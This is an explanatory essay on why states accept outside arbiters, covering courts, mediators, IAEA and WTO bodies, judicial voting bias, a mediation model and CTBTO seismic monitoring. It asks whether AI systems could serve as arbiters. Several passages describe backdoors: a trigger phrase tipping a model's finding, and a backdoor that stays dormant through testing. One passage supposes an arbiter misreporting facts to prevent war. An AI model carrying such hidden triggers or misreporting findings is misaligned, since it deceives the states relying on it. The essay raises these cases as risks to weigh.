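# What makes states accept a technical system as a neutral arbiter

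## What an arbiter between states does, and what accepting one means

States dispute facts as well as interests. One government may record a tremor and call it a nuclear test, while another calls it an earthquake. Sometimes the two agree to let an outsider settle the question. An arbiter, in the broad sense, is a person, body or system whose finding the parties to a dispute have agreed to use. It can be a panel of judges, a team of inspectors or a network of seismometers, and in principle it could be an AI system. Some arbiters rule against powerful states and keep working for decades, while others lose their access or their members. These outcomes differ partly because some arbiters do jobs that require much more of the losing side.

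### Four tasks

In an invented example, two states, Arden and Belmar, share a river border and have a treaty that bans "heavy weapons" within ten kilometres of the water. One night an explosion wrecks a Belmar customs post and kills two guards. Belmar blames Arden, but Arden's government says the post's fuel tank blew up.

At a minimum, an arbiter measures what happened. Microphones and seismometers along the river record a blast at 02:14. Their data place it within 150 metres of the post and put its force at a few kilograms of TNT, but don't show who was responsible.

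Finding facts goes further. Investigators compare the readings with the crater, the metal fragments and the witnesses' accounts, and conclude that a 120-millimetre mortar shell, fired from the Arden bank, hit the post. The next step is to reach a verdict on whether this broke a rule. The treaty's drafters never listed the weapons they meant by "heavy weapons", so somebody has to decide whether a 120-millimetre mortar is one. Finally, the arbiter might order a remedy, such as requiring Arden to compensate the families and pull its mortars back.

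Each of these tasks gives the arbiter more power than the last because it leaves the losing side less to argue about. After the measurement, Arden can still blame the fuel tank. After the investigators report, it can only argue that a mortar is not a heavy weapon, and after a verdict it can only dispute the penalty. The arbiter's discretion, its room to choose between defensible answers, usually grows with each task too. Even measurement involves some discretion, because an engineer decided where to put the microphones and how loud a bang must be before the network logs it.

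Under the *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, agreed at The Hague in 1907, a commission of inquiry only establishes facts. Its report has "in no way the character of an Award", and the parties remain free to decide how to respond. The convention recommends such commissions only for disputes "involving neither honour nor vital interests", which might well exclude a dispute over the deaths of two guards. The United Nations' 1992 handbook on settling disputes describes a wider kind of inquiry, which may also determine violations and suggest remedies. One of its examples is the Dogger Bank case, which followed the Russian fleet's firing on British fishing boats in 1904.

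### Mediators, monitors and courts

A mediator works towards a deal, which need not rest on any view of what happened. Under the 1907 convention, the mediator reconciles opposing claims and soothes resentment. The mediator's proposals are only advice, and the role ends once either side rejects them. A mediator could persuade Arden to pay into a fund for the guards' families while each government kept its own account of the fuel tank.

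A monitor is a party that relies on an instrument's readings, and the host is the state where the instrument stands. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) points out that states constantly watch one another, by satellite and other means, whether or not any agreement exists. If Belmar photographs Arden's mortars from orbit, Belmar is monitoring Arden, but Arden has never agreed to use the pictures. If both governments agree to use the readings of one shared network, the network becomes an arbiter, though a limited one that only measures.

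A court is an arbiter with the power to judge and to prescribe, and its judges are in place before the dispute begins. Arbitration in the narrower legal sense also ends in a binding decision. According to the United Nations handbook, the difference is that the parties choose the arbitrators in arbitration but have much less say over who sits on a standing court.

### Four arbiters at work

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), in Vienna, runs a worldwide network of stations that detect the tremors, sounds and radioactive particles of a nuclear explosion. The network will have 337 stations when complete. The CTBTO analyses the data and passes them to its member states. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, it does not yet have formal authority to confirm that a test took place, because the treaty still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs to enter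 into force.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its tools, which include material accounts and visits by inspectors, are called safeguards, and Patton and Podvig write that specialists have long considered them the gold standard for verification. The agency's staff take measurements and find facts, while its 35-state Board of Governors can judge whether a government has kept its obligations.

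At the World Trade Organization (WTO), panels decide whether a member's trade measures break WTO agreements. A member that loses and does not comply can face authorised retaliation. An Appellate Body heard appeals until December 2019, when it was left with too few members to do so after the United States had blocked new appointments.

The fourth case is ball-tracking cameras in tennis and cricket, and video review in football. These systems measure where a ball or a player was, which often settles the call immediately under the rules of the game. Although the stakes are much lower, sport is comparable to the other three cases because national federations, like states, can refuse a technology. India's cricket board, for example, resisted for years a review system that other boards were using. Sport also produces thousands of decisions a season, far more than any treaty body, so its errors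 are easier to count.

### Consent, and the four parts of acceptance

Inside a country, a defendant who ignores a summons can still lose the case, and the state can enforce the judgment. Arbiters between states start without these powers. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, says that it cannot take up a dispute on its own initiative and that the states involved must have consented. They can consent through a special agreement about one dispute, a clause in a treaty (more than 300 treaties contain one), or a general declaration that accepts the court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has made one. Even a general declaration can carry reservations. The UN's *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* listed declarations from 74 of the 193 UN members in mid-2024.

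The risk a government takes by consenting depends on when it consents. A state that signs a clause years ahead does not know whether it will be the accuser or the accused, whereas Arden, asked to consent the morning after the explosion, can probably tell which it will be.

Consent also fixes the mandate, which is the set of questions the parties have authorised an arbiter to answer. States have kept some classes of dispute out of arbitration treaties, and the United Nations handbook lists territorial integrity and military activities among them. Under the 1907 convention, a government gives away little when it agrees to an inquiry. The parties define in advance the facts the commission may examine. The commission needs permission to work on a state's territory, and the parties promise it help only "as fully as they may think possible".

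Because the state keeps so much control, its signature is weak evidence of how it will behave later. Acceptance means how a state acts towards an arbiter, whatever its ministers say in public. It has four parts, and a state can do one without the others: joining, giving data or access, complying with a finding that goes against it, and staying in.

Iran belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most of the world's states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check. It remains a member while giving inspectors access to one site and withholding it at others. In November 2026, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Iran had not let inspectors into the facilities that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. In the previous quarter, the agency had inspected only the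 undamaged power plant at Bushehr. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, calls access "Iran's legal obligation" in Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, says in Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that holding Iran responsible for the disruption reverses cause and effect and blames the victim of the attacks. Leaving the treaty would be a separate step, which Iranian members of parliament were debating in November 2026, according to the headline of Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

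The United States has rejected a ruling of the ICJ without leaving the institution. Nicaragua sued it there in 1984 over American support for the Contra rebels and won. According to UN News (2024), the United States refused to accept the ruling and vetoed a resolution when Nicaragua turned to the Security Council. As a UN member, it could still appear before the court. The United Nations calls failure to comply with a judgment "exceptional in practice". The consent rule probably helps explain this, since a government that expects to defy the court can often keep a case from reaching it.

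States can also keep limiting their weapons after inspections stop. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Both governments then pledged to respect its numerical limits although, as Patton and Podvig note, both had suspended all verification. Pledging to keep to a limit is not quite the same as complying with a finding, and without inspectors neither side could easily check the other.

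A state can join a system without committing to it fully. The United States and China signed the test-ban treaty in 1996 but have never ratified it. Russia ratified it in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023. All three are still signatories, which entitles them to raw and processed data from the treaty's monitoring network.

### What "neutral" covers

People who call an arbiter neutral or fair may mean any of several things. An arbiter is impartial if it has no preference between the parties, and independent if no party can punish or remove it for a finding that party dislikes. It is accurate if it correctly determines what happened, and predictable if it treats like cases alike, so that the parties can tell in advance how it will handle theirs.

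An arbiter can have any one of these and lack the rest:

- Impartial only: an umpire who tosses a coin before every ruling, and whom either government can dismiss the next day.
- Independent only: a judge with a post for life who dislikes Belmar, skims the evidence and rules according to mood.
- Accurate only: Belmar's own army laboratory. It identifies the shell correctly, but its staff want Belmar to win, the minister can close it, and nobody outside can guess which incidents it will report on.
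- Predictable only: a clerk on Arden's payroll who finds for Arden every time.

Tossing a coin has a precedent in arbitration between states. Under the 1907 convention, if the parties and the powers they turn to for help cannot agree on an umpire, lots decide between the remaining candidates, none of whom may be a national of either side. Chance is a good way to choose a person without favour, but it cannot establish facts such as who fired a mortar.

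A neutral arbiter is impartial and independent, and its errors do not fall more heavily on one party. The condition about errors matters a great deal for technical systems. Suppose the microphones along the river stand mostly on high ground facing Arden, and miss one in ten of the shells that Arden fires and four in ten of those that Belmar fires. Arden would be right to object to this network, even though it is impartial and even if no government could switch it off.

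Three further terms describe where an arbiter comes from and who can check or control it. Provenance covers who made a system, from what parts or data, and under whose law. Inspectability is how far each party can check what the system is and how it reached a result. Governance is the set of rules on who appoints, funds, changes, overrules and ends an arbiter. If a company in Arden built the microphones, Belmar would worry about provenance, and in particular about a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour in hardware, software or a model that only its maker knows how to trigger. Belmar's engineers might worry less if they could open the casings and rerun the calculations from the raw recordings. But these checks would not help if Arden's parliament paid the whole budget and could stop paying after a finding it disliked.

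### AI models in plain words

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as text or images, into outputs, such as a prediction or an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) explains that today's models learn their tasks from examples, called training data, whereas conventional software follows instructions that a programmer wrote by hand. Inside the model, layers of simple units pass signals to one another, and the strength of each connection is stored as a number called a weight. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, and it does this over billions or trillions of examples. What the model has learned is stored in the weights, so anyone who can alter them can alter its behaviour.

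The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress, describes how a language model works. The model learns from text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words), and it writes by predicting which token is likely to come next. Developers usually refine the model afterwards, for instance by rewarding answers they like and penalising those they don't. A maker's choices therefore influence the model through the text it learns from and the answers its developers reward.

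The model is also only part of what a user interacts with. Bengio and colleagues reserve the word "system" for one or more models combined with the other components of a working product, such as a chat window or a filter that blocks certain content. If two governments examined the model but not the filter, they would miss part of what produces the answer.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own computers and only let outsiders send in questions. The USCC glossary suggests that open weights may let other developers understand, audit and recreate a model. The claim about recreating seems too strong, since the glossary's own definitions include training data only in the fuller "open-source" release. The weights are also a very long list of numbers, so an inspector can't look up what the model will do with a mortar shell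 as they could in a rulebook.

Arden and Belmar could give a language model the sensor records, the witness statements and the text of their treaty. It would answer questions at every level, from the force of the blast to the sum Arden owes, in the same fluent prose. If the model had a backdoor, a harmless-looking phrase in Arden's written statement might tip the finding Arden's way, and only the company that trained the model would know about it.

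## Why states accept an outside arbiter, and how neutrality can be tested

If an arbiter ordered Arden to compensate the guards' families, Arden could refuse, and both governments know this before they sign anything. Any account of why states accept arbiters therefore has to explain why the losing state would comply, and establish whether compliance is more likely when the judges need the goodwill of the governments in front of them.

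### Should judges depend on the states they judge?

Posner and Yoo (2005), in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, attribute compliance to repeated dealings. Two neighbours may want each other's land and still respect the border, because each expects retaliation for a raid. This restraint can break down when they disagree about where the border is. Treaties between the United States and Mexico made the Rio Grande part of their border. The border would move if the river shifted slowly through erosion, but stay in place if the river jumped to a new course. After a flood in 1864, the river had a new course, no good record showed where it had run just before, and both countries claimed the land in between, known as the Chamizal tract.

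Each government could hire scientists, but each could also hold back records that helped the other side. A tribunal can demand the records, hear both sets of experts and end up better informed than either government. The loser then has roughly the same reason to comply as it had to respect the border. It also wants to use tribunals again, and a state that routinely defied rulings could not credibly propose a tribunal. In Posner and Yoo's account, a state complies when these future benefits outweigh what it loses by complying.

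Posner and Yoo argue that "dependent" tribunals, where states keep control over the judges, have a better record than "independent" ones. In their account, arbitrators on a dependent tribunal who hope for more work have to stay within the range of outcomes that both governments prefer to a fight. If they favour the stronger state, weaker states will refuse to appoint them. A judge on an independent court has a fixed term, and states have accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, so the judge has less to fear and may pursue a moral ideal or the interests of states outside the dispute.

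In the Chamizal case, the arbitrators divided the disputed tract in 1911, and the United States rejected the award, claiming that the arbitrators had disobeyed their instructions. This fits the prediction that states defy arbiters who exceed their mandate, but the example is awkward because the tribunal was a dependent one.

Posner and Yoo used a broader survey of 467 arbitrations between 1794 and 1989. It has information on compliance for 220 of them, and the loser complied in 206 of those (94%). Posner and Yoo note that the rate would drop to 44% if the loser had not complied in any of the other 247, and that the survey's compiler never explained what counted as compliance.

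A modern example is the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which began work in 1981 after the hostage crisis in Tehran. Each government appointed three of the nine judges, and those six chose the other three from other countries. The tribunal resolved nearly all of about 3,900 claims, awarding more than $2 billion to American claimants and about $1 billion to Iranian ones. But the United States had moved part of Iran's frozen assets to a foreign bank to pay awards, so Americans who won could collect without Iran having to decide again to comply. Compliance may have been high as much because of this arrangement as because of how the two governments chose the judges.

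In *Why States Create International Tribunals*, Helfer and Slaughter (2005) replied that Posner and Yoo were attacking a claim nobody had made. Helfer and Slaughter's earlier checklist for an effective court had thirteen items, and independence was only one of them. They also objected that Posner and Yoo had left out many tribunals that private people can petition directly. They argued that such access matters because it gives people inside a country a ruling to use against their own government. In Posner and Yoo's own table, the three tribunals that scored highest on both independence and effectiveness were the European Union's Court of Justice, the European Court of Human Rights and the WTO's Appellate Body.

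Posner and Yoo thought the European courts succeeded because of Europe's unusual political and economic unity. Helfer and Slaughter found this unpersuasive and pointed out that governments kept creating international courts, even though they supposedly had no reason to want them. In *Why Do States Create New International Courts and Tribunals?* (2006), an essay on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Helfer counted more than a dozen new courts in fifteen years and noted growing caseloads. Posner and Yoo attribute such bursts of court-building to optimism after great conflicts, including the Cold War, and doubt that the courts will survive ordinary politics.

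Helfer and Slaughter argue that states accept an independent court because it makes their promises believable. A government that promises open markets to a hundred others is easier to trust if a body it doesn't control will rule on violations. They call the arrangement "constrained independence" because states still choose the judges and write the rules, and judges care about their standing with other lawyers. Three years later, Opinio Juris' *Competition and Control* (2008) challenged Helfer's view that such constraints were strong enough. The Appellate Body, one of the three top scorers, has since lost the ability to hear appeals.

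The evidence can't settle whether independent tribunals are more effective, partly because states choose which disputes to send where. They may save their hardest cases for the best courts, which would lower those courts' compliance rates. They may also settle early when they can predict how a good court will rule, which would make it look underused. Posner and Yoo admit this and fall back on the weaker claim that there is no evidence that independent tribunals do better. That claim seems defensible, but the stronger claim, that independence prevents tribunals from being effective, is hard to reconcile with their own table.

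Posner and Yoo's argument also depends on both governments having power over the arbitrator. Because a dependent arbitrator needs the goodwill of both, their pressures may cancel out. If only Belmar could dismiss or reward the arbitrator, nothing would offset its influence. The argument therefore supports joint control, but not an arbiter that answers to one side.

### Who inspects whom in arms control

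Rivals sometimes do without an outsider. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) sorts 99 mechanisms for verifying arms-control agreements, such as inspections, by who does the checking. The mechanisms come from an Uppsala University dataset covering 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two states, the parties checked each other in 58 of 61 cases, or 95%.

Under the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while inspectors from the other side did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes this arrangement and reports that in agreements among many states, by contrast, institutions supplied the inspectors in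 47% of cases. Large groups of governments can't easily organise visits to one another, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

The second of those reasons should matter most in a challenge verification, where one state suspects another of cheating and demands a check. Institutional bodies handle 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the dataset, although they make up only 21% of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues conclude that institutional credibility is important in hostile situations.

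This may be right, but thirteen cases is a very small sample, and recoding two of them would cut the share to barely half. The comparison with 21% also exaggerates the contrast, because challenge verifications cluster in agreements among many states, where institutions are common anyway. If all thirteen came from such agreements, we would expect about six to be institutional. The dataset also counts provisions in agreements, whether or not states ever use them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states don't use formal challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great-power patron.

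### What judges' votes reveal

Courts often publish each judge's vote, a record that inspectors usually don't leave. Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, tested statistically whether ICJ judges vote in the interests of the states that appoint them. They found strong evidence that judges favour those states, and also states about as wealthy as their own. Judges sided with their home state about 90% of the time.

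A judge's single vote for their own country doesn't prove bias, since the country may be in the right, but voting for it 90 per cent of the time is harder to excuse. When each party has a judge on the bench and both judges vote for their own side, at least one of them is wrong. The judges need not be consciously partisan, because a lawyer trained in Arden may find Arden's reading of a treaty more natural.

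Bias among judges does not always bias the court's decisions. A government before the ICJ can insist on having a judge of its own nationality, so two loyal votes often cancel out and the other judges decide. Judges' preference for states about as wealthy as their own is more worrying, because it could influence those other judges too. If most of them came from rich countries, a poor country would be at a disadvantage against a rich one.

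There is less evidence of bias at the European Court of Human Rights, which has one judge from each member state, who sits in cases against that state. Erik Voeten, a political scientist, analysed dissents there in a 2008 study and found no evidence that judges systematically followed cultural or geopolitical loyalties. He did find some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own government. Judges differed most clearly on policy, and some were more willing than others to defer to governments on human rights. Judges from formerly socialist countries were more likely to find violations by their own governments.

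The career effect might come from a rule that the court later changed. Until 2010, judges could seek another term, which gave them a reason to please the government that had nominated them. Molbæk-Steensig reports in *Judicial independence and impartiality* that after the change to a single term, judges wrote more opinions criticising the states that had appointed them and fewer defending those states. This before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, and it covers what judges write, not who wins. Still, the shift is what one would expect if the hope of reappointment had discouraged judges from criticising those states.

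At the European Union's Court of Justice, where terms are still renewable, governments consider a judge's ideology when deciding on reappointment. *Shaping the Bench*, a study of every potential reappointment there, finds that secret voting does not protect judges from this. Reappointment is nevertheless common because governments also want a judge who is influential within the court, and the study disputes the belief that renewable terms weaken independence.

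A judge on either European court who seeks another term depends on one government, whereas Posner and Yoo's arbitrator has to please two opposing governments to get more work.

### Why a mediator who only wants peace may not be believed

An arbiter that favours neither side can still lack credibility. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) demonstrates this with a mathematical model of mediation. In the model, one state is content with the present division of some territory but doesn't know whether its opponent would fight to change it. A mediator with some information about the opponent can advise the first state on how much to concede.

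Suppose Arden holds 60% of a disputed valley and Belmar holds 40%. In a war, Belmar would have a 60% chance of winning the whole valley, and the war would cost Arden the equivalent of 30% of it. Belmar's cost is secret and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40%. Belmar would rather fight than keep its present share if its cost is below 20%, so there is a 50% chance that it is willing to fight. The mediator has a tip about whether Belmar is willing, and such tips are right 60% of the time.

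Arden makes one offer, and Belmar takes it or goes to war. If Arden hears "Belmar won't fight" and believes it, its best offer is half the valley. If it hears and believes "Belmar will fight", its best offer is about 58%. Kydd's model, with his own illustrative values, then gives these risks of war:

| The mediator's tip | Risk if it tells Arden "Belmar won't fight" | Risk if it tells Arden "Belmar will fight" |
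|---|---|---|
| Belmar won't fight | 20% | 3.3% |
| Belmar will fight | 30% | 5% |

The top-left figure shows how the calculation works. Given the tip, there is still a 40% chance that Belmar's cost of war is below 20%. An offer of half the valley satisfies Belmar unless its cost is below 10%. The chance of that is half of 40%, or 20%.

In both rows, war is less likely if the mediator warns that Belmar will fight, so a mediator who cares only about avoiding war will give that warning whatever the tip was. Arden can work this out, so it ignores the warning and relies on its own guess. Its best offer is then 55% of the valley, with a 12.5% risk of war. If the mediator gave honest advice and Arden believed it, the average risk in this example would be the same, but Arden would give away slightly less land.

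A mediator that favours one state doesn't want it to make needless concessions, so the mediator has a reason to tell that state when its opponent is unlikely to fight. This makes the mediator believable when it warns that the opponent will fight. Kydd compares two real cases. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, whose sympathies were with Britain, had an envoy tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that the British would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Galtieri didn't believe it. In 1999 Russia's envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade as NATO prepared a ground invasion. Serbia's leader, who regarded Russia as friendly, accepted NATO's terms. Two cases can't establish much, and Kydd acknowledges a rival account of the Serbian case in which the invasion threat was unimportant.

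Mediators may also be credible for reasons other than bias. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, builds on Kydd's model and argues that mediators from democracies have a stronger reason to be honest with both sides, because their media are more likely to expose deception.

Whether Kydd's lesson applies to a machine with no stake in who wins depends on whether the machine is designed to promote peace. Kydd's unbiased mediator doesn't care who gets the valley, but it does care about peace, which makes its advice unreliable. Kydd accepts that a wholly indifferent adviser can be truthful, like a stranger who is asked for the time and has no reason to lie. A system that reported its best estimate and gained nothing from a settlement would be like the stranger, but one designed to calm the parties down would have the mediator's problem. Even an arbiter that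 only finds facts could be tempted to misreport them if it had reason to fear that an honest report would start a war.

Indifference doesn't stop the parties from lying, since Belmar has as much reason to bluff to the system as to Arden. Economists have designed theoretical mediators that follow a fixed rule to get the parties to tell the truth, but the rule sometimes requires the mediator to allow a conflict it could have prevented. Kydd objects that no real mediator between states would do this. A machine could, although it is hard to imagine a government agreeing to it.

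### A test of even-handedness

In the voting studies, researchers have to infer bias from patterns in the votes because nobody can look up which state deserved to win each case. A technical system can sometimes be tested more directly, by giving it cases in which the truth is already known.

A fair way to test an arbiter's neutrality is to compare the share of each party's innocent acts that it wrongly condemns. Counting how often it finds against each party is a poorer test, because if Belmar breaks the treaty twice as often as Arden, a perfect arbiter will condemn Belmar twice as often.

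Suppose the arbiter examines 100 innocent acts by Arden and 100 by Belmar, and wrongly condemns 2 of Arden's and 8 of Belmar's. It is right in 190 of 200 cases, so its makers could truthfully claim 95% accuracy. But it is not neutral, because it is four times as likely to condemn an innocent act by Belmar as one by Arden.

The same comparison is needed for actual violations, because an arbiter can also favour a party by overlooking them. The microphones that missed more of Belmar's shells than Arden's favoured Belmar in this way. An arbiter is even-handed if its rate of false condemnations and its rate of missed violations are each about the same for all parties.

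Small samples make this hard to establish. If each of the ten false condemnations were equally likely to fall on either party, a split of 8 to 2 or worse would turn up about one time in ten, so Belmar would have reason for suspicion but not proof. With 1,000 innocent acts on each side and a split of 80 to 20, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. Few treaties will generate that many disputes, so the test would have to rely largely on past or invented cases, which may differ from the actual dispute.

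A coin toss that neither government can replace counts as a neutral arbiter, because it wrongly condemns half of each party's innocent acts and misses half of each party's guilty ones. A state deciding whether to accept an arbiter therefore needs to know its overall accuracy as well as how its errors are divided between the parties.

A state may refuse even an honest arbiter if a rival built it. Suppose engineers in Belmar build a system that wrongly condemns 3 in 100 innocent acts by either side and misses equally few violations by each. If Belmar's government can alter it or switch it off after a finding it dislikes, the system isn't independent and so isn't neutral. If Belmar hands control to a body that neither government can dominate, the system meets the whole definition of neutrality, but Arden may still refuse it. A backdoor could stay inactive through thousands of test cases and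 activate only in the dispute Belmar most wanted to win, so Arden couldn't tell from even a perfect test record whether the engineers were honest.

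## Measurement without a verdict in nuclear test monitoring

Arden would have less to fear from a system it shared with Belmar if it owned some of the instruments, received every reading and kept the right to decide what the readings meant. States set up nuclear test monitoring on roughly these terms. The CTBTO supplies the measurements, and each government judges for itself whether they came from a nuclear explosion. The United States, Russia and China have all stayed in the network on this basis, even though the United States accuses the other two of secret tests. Because the CTBTO leaves that judgment to governments, an American accusation against China remained unresolved in 2026.

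### From a tremor to a bulletin

An underground explosion squeezes the rock around it and sends out a compressional wave, in which the ground moves back and forth along the direction of travel. Earthquakes, which mostly occur when rock slides along a fault, tend to produce stronger shear waves, in which the ground moves from side to side. A compressional wave reaches a station 720 kilometres away in about a minute and a half.

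The station sends its recording by satellite or cable to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Software there compares the average strength of the ground's motion over a short window with its average over a long one, and records a signal when the ratio passes a set threshold (Kitov, 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*). Lowering the threshold catches more small events but also lists more noise as signals. Some stations are arrays of many sensors, whose combined recordings make a real signal stand out. In theory, sixteen sensors can detect a signal a quarter as strong as the weakest that one sensor can detect, though the gain is smaller in practice.

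Computers then work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, governments receive automatic event lists one, four and six hours after an event, as data from more stations come in. Human analysts correct these lists and issue a Reviewed Event Bulletin within two days. Kitov estimates that about 60% of the events in the bulletin start from the last automatic list. Analysts find the rest in other ways, including searching the recordings from scratch.

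Waves can reveal that something exploded, but they can't reliably show that it was nuclear. The centre needs radioactive particles or gases to show that, and these may take days or weeks to drift to a station. Analysts use weather data to trace them back to the area they could have come from.

The bulletins and raw recordings go to national data centres, which are usually earthquake institutes or radiation agencies. Norway's is the seismology foundation NORSAR, according to its *New nuclear test by North Korea*. The network links more than 100 such centres, and the CTBTO supplies software and training to governments that lack their own, so a small state can repeat the analysis.

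### Who decides what an event was

Under the treaty's protocol (CTBTO, 2023), the centre's bulletins are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", and those judgements remain the responsibility of the member states.

Besides measuring events, the centre applies agreed criteria to screen out those that look like earthquakes or ordinary blasting, and gives each event a numerical score for how well it meets them. An event stays on the list only because the centre couldn't screen it out, not because the centre has judged it to be a nuclear explosion. A government that distrusts the standard filter can ask the centre to apply criteria or install software that the government supplies, free of charge. The results then count as that government's product.

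All members have a right to "open, equal, timely and convenient access" to the data, raw or processed, and signatories already have this access. Article IV of the treaty, reproduced in Nuke Watch's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, also entitles members to learn the techniques the centre uses. The host states own and operate the stations, but the organisation's staff in Vienna have authority over the whole network.

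Governments can also use technical evidence from their own satellites and sensors, provided they gather it in accordance with international law. This right matters most to the richest states, and it weakens the equality that shared data creates among states. A powerful government may have better evidence than the network provides, and it is not obliged to publish it.

Even after an on-site inspection, governments would judge whether a state had broken the treaty. The inspectors would report facts, which an Executive Council of 51 member states would then consider. A state that joins therefore risks having its tremors recorded, but the scientists in Vienna cannot rule that it violated the treaty.

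### How rivals came to trust the same instruments

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight Western and Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts to determine whether a nuclear test ban could be monitored. They agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, which they expected to detect explosions of a few kilotons. Within months, American scientists used data from new underground tests to argue that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had concluded. Soviet officials saw this as a retreat from an agreed result. The new data came from American tests in the United States, so Soviet scientists could not check them independently.

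The Group of Scientific Experts, which began work in Geneva in 1976, had members from both blocs and from neutral countries. They designed an international exchange of seismic data and rehearsed it in large trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995, before there was a treaty to verify. Governments could see how the system performed, and who received what data, before they had to rely on it. Much of the present network's design comes from this work.

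In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and that summer American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The project had political value, and it also gave them direct measurements of how the rock there carries seismic waves, which were relevant to a long-running dispute.

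In 1974 the two superpowers had agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The agreement did not take effect until 1990, a delay that Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, attributes to mutual distrust and allegations of cheating. Michael Krepon, in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, recalls that under President Reagan it was stuck in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet violations. The arguments turned partly on a formula for converting the size of a tremor into the size of a bomb:

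mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Here mb is the magnitude of the compressional wave and Y is the explosive yield in kilotons of TNT. Seismologists commonly use these constants for explosions in hard rock like that at the Kazakh site. A one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 4.45, and each tenfold increase in yield adds 0.75, so a test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of about 6.08.

The first constant depends on the ground. Under Nevada, where the United States tested, the deep rock is hot and absorbs much of the wave. The colder rock under eastern Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same bomb registers as a larger tremor. An analyst who used the Nevada constant of 4.15 instead of 4.45 would mistake a lawful Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons for a gross violation. The analyst would measure a magnitude of 6.08, subtract 4.15, divide the difference of 1.93 by 0.75, and arrive at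 a yield of about 375 kilotons.

The measurement in this example isn't neutral, because the error affects only Soviet tests, even though the seismometers work correctly and the analyst may have no wish to blame Moscow. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because every new Soviet test would seem too large by the same factor.

The remedy was to measure some explosions without relying on seismic waves. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each government let the other's technicians place instruments in the ground close to one of its bombs, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. Such instruments track the shock wave as it crushes a cable, which gives a yield without any assumption about the deep rock. Both sides could then compare the result with their seismic estimates. The 1974 agreement came into force two years later, although improved relations between Washington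 and Moscow probably mattered at least as much as the better measurements.

Calibration is still a problem where nobody has made such a check. For North Korea's largest test, NORSAR's *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* estimated a yield of 120 kilotons from a magnitude of 5.8. The formula above gives 63 kilotons for the same magnitude. A formula from Physics Today's *Did North Korea conduct a nuclear test?*, with constants of 4.262 and 0.973, gives about 38. Nobody doubted that it was a nuclear test, but the threefold spread would matter if the law set a limit of 100 kilotons.

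### The tremor of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and was preparing for others with yields of hundreds of tons. He named one date: "China conducted one such yield-producing nuclear test on June 22 of 2020" (Michigan Public, 2026). He also accused China of decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), the speech was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory.

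The CTBTO (2026) responded the same day. Its head, Robert Floyd, said the network had not detected "any event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" on that date, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed that finding. He added that the network can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

Eleven days later, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, made the American case more specific by describing a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, China's old test site. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded it from 720 kilometres away. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He declined to say how large the test might have been, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret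 Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

Floyd then issued a second statement, in which the CTBTO (2026) reported that the network had detected two very small events at 09:18 UTC, twelve seconds apart. Both were far below 500 tonnes, too weak for the organisation to identify their cause with any confidence from its own recordings.

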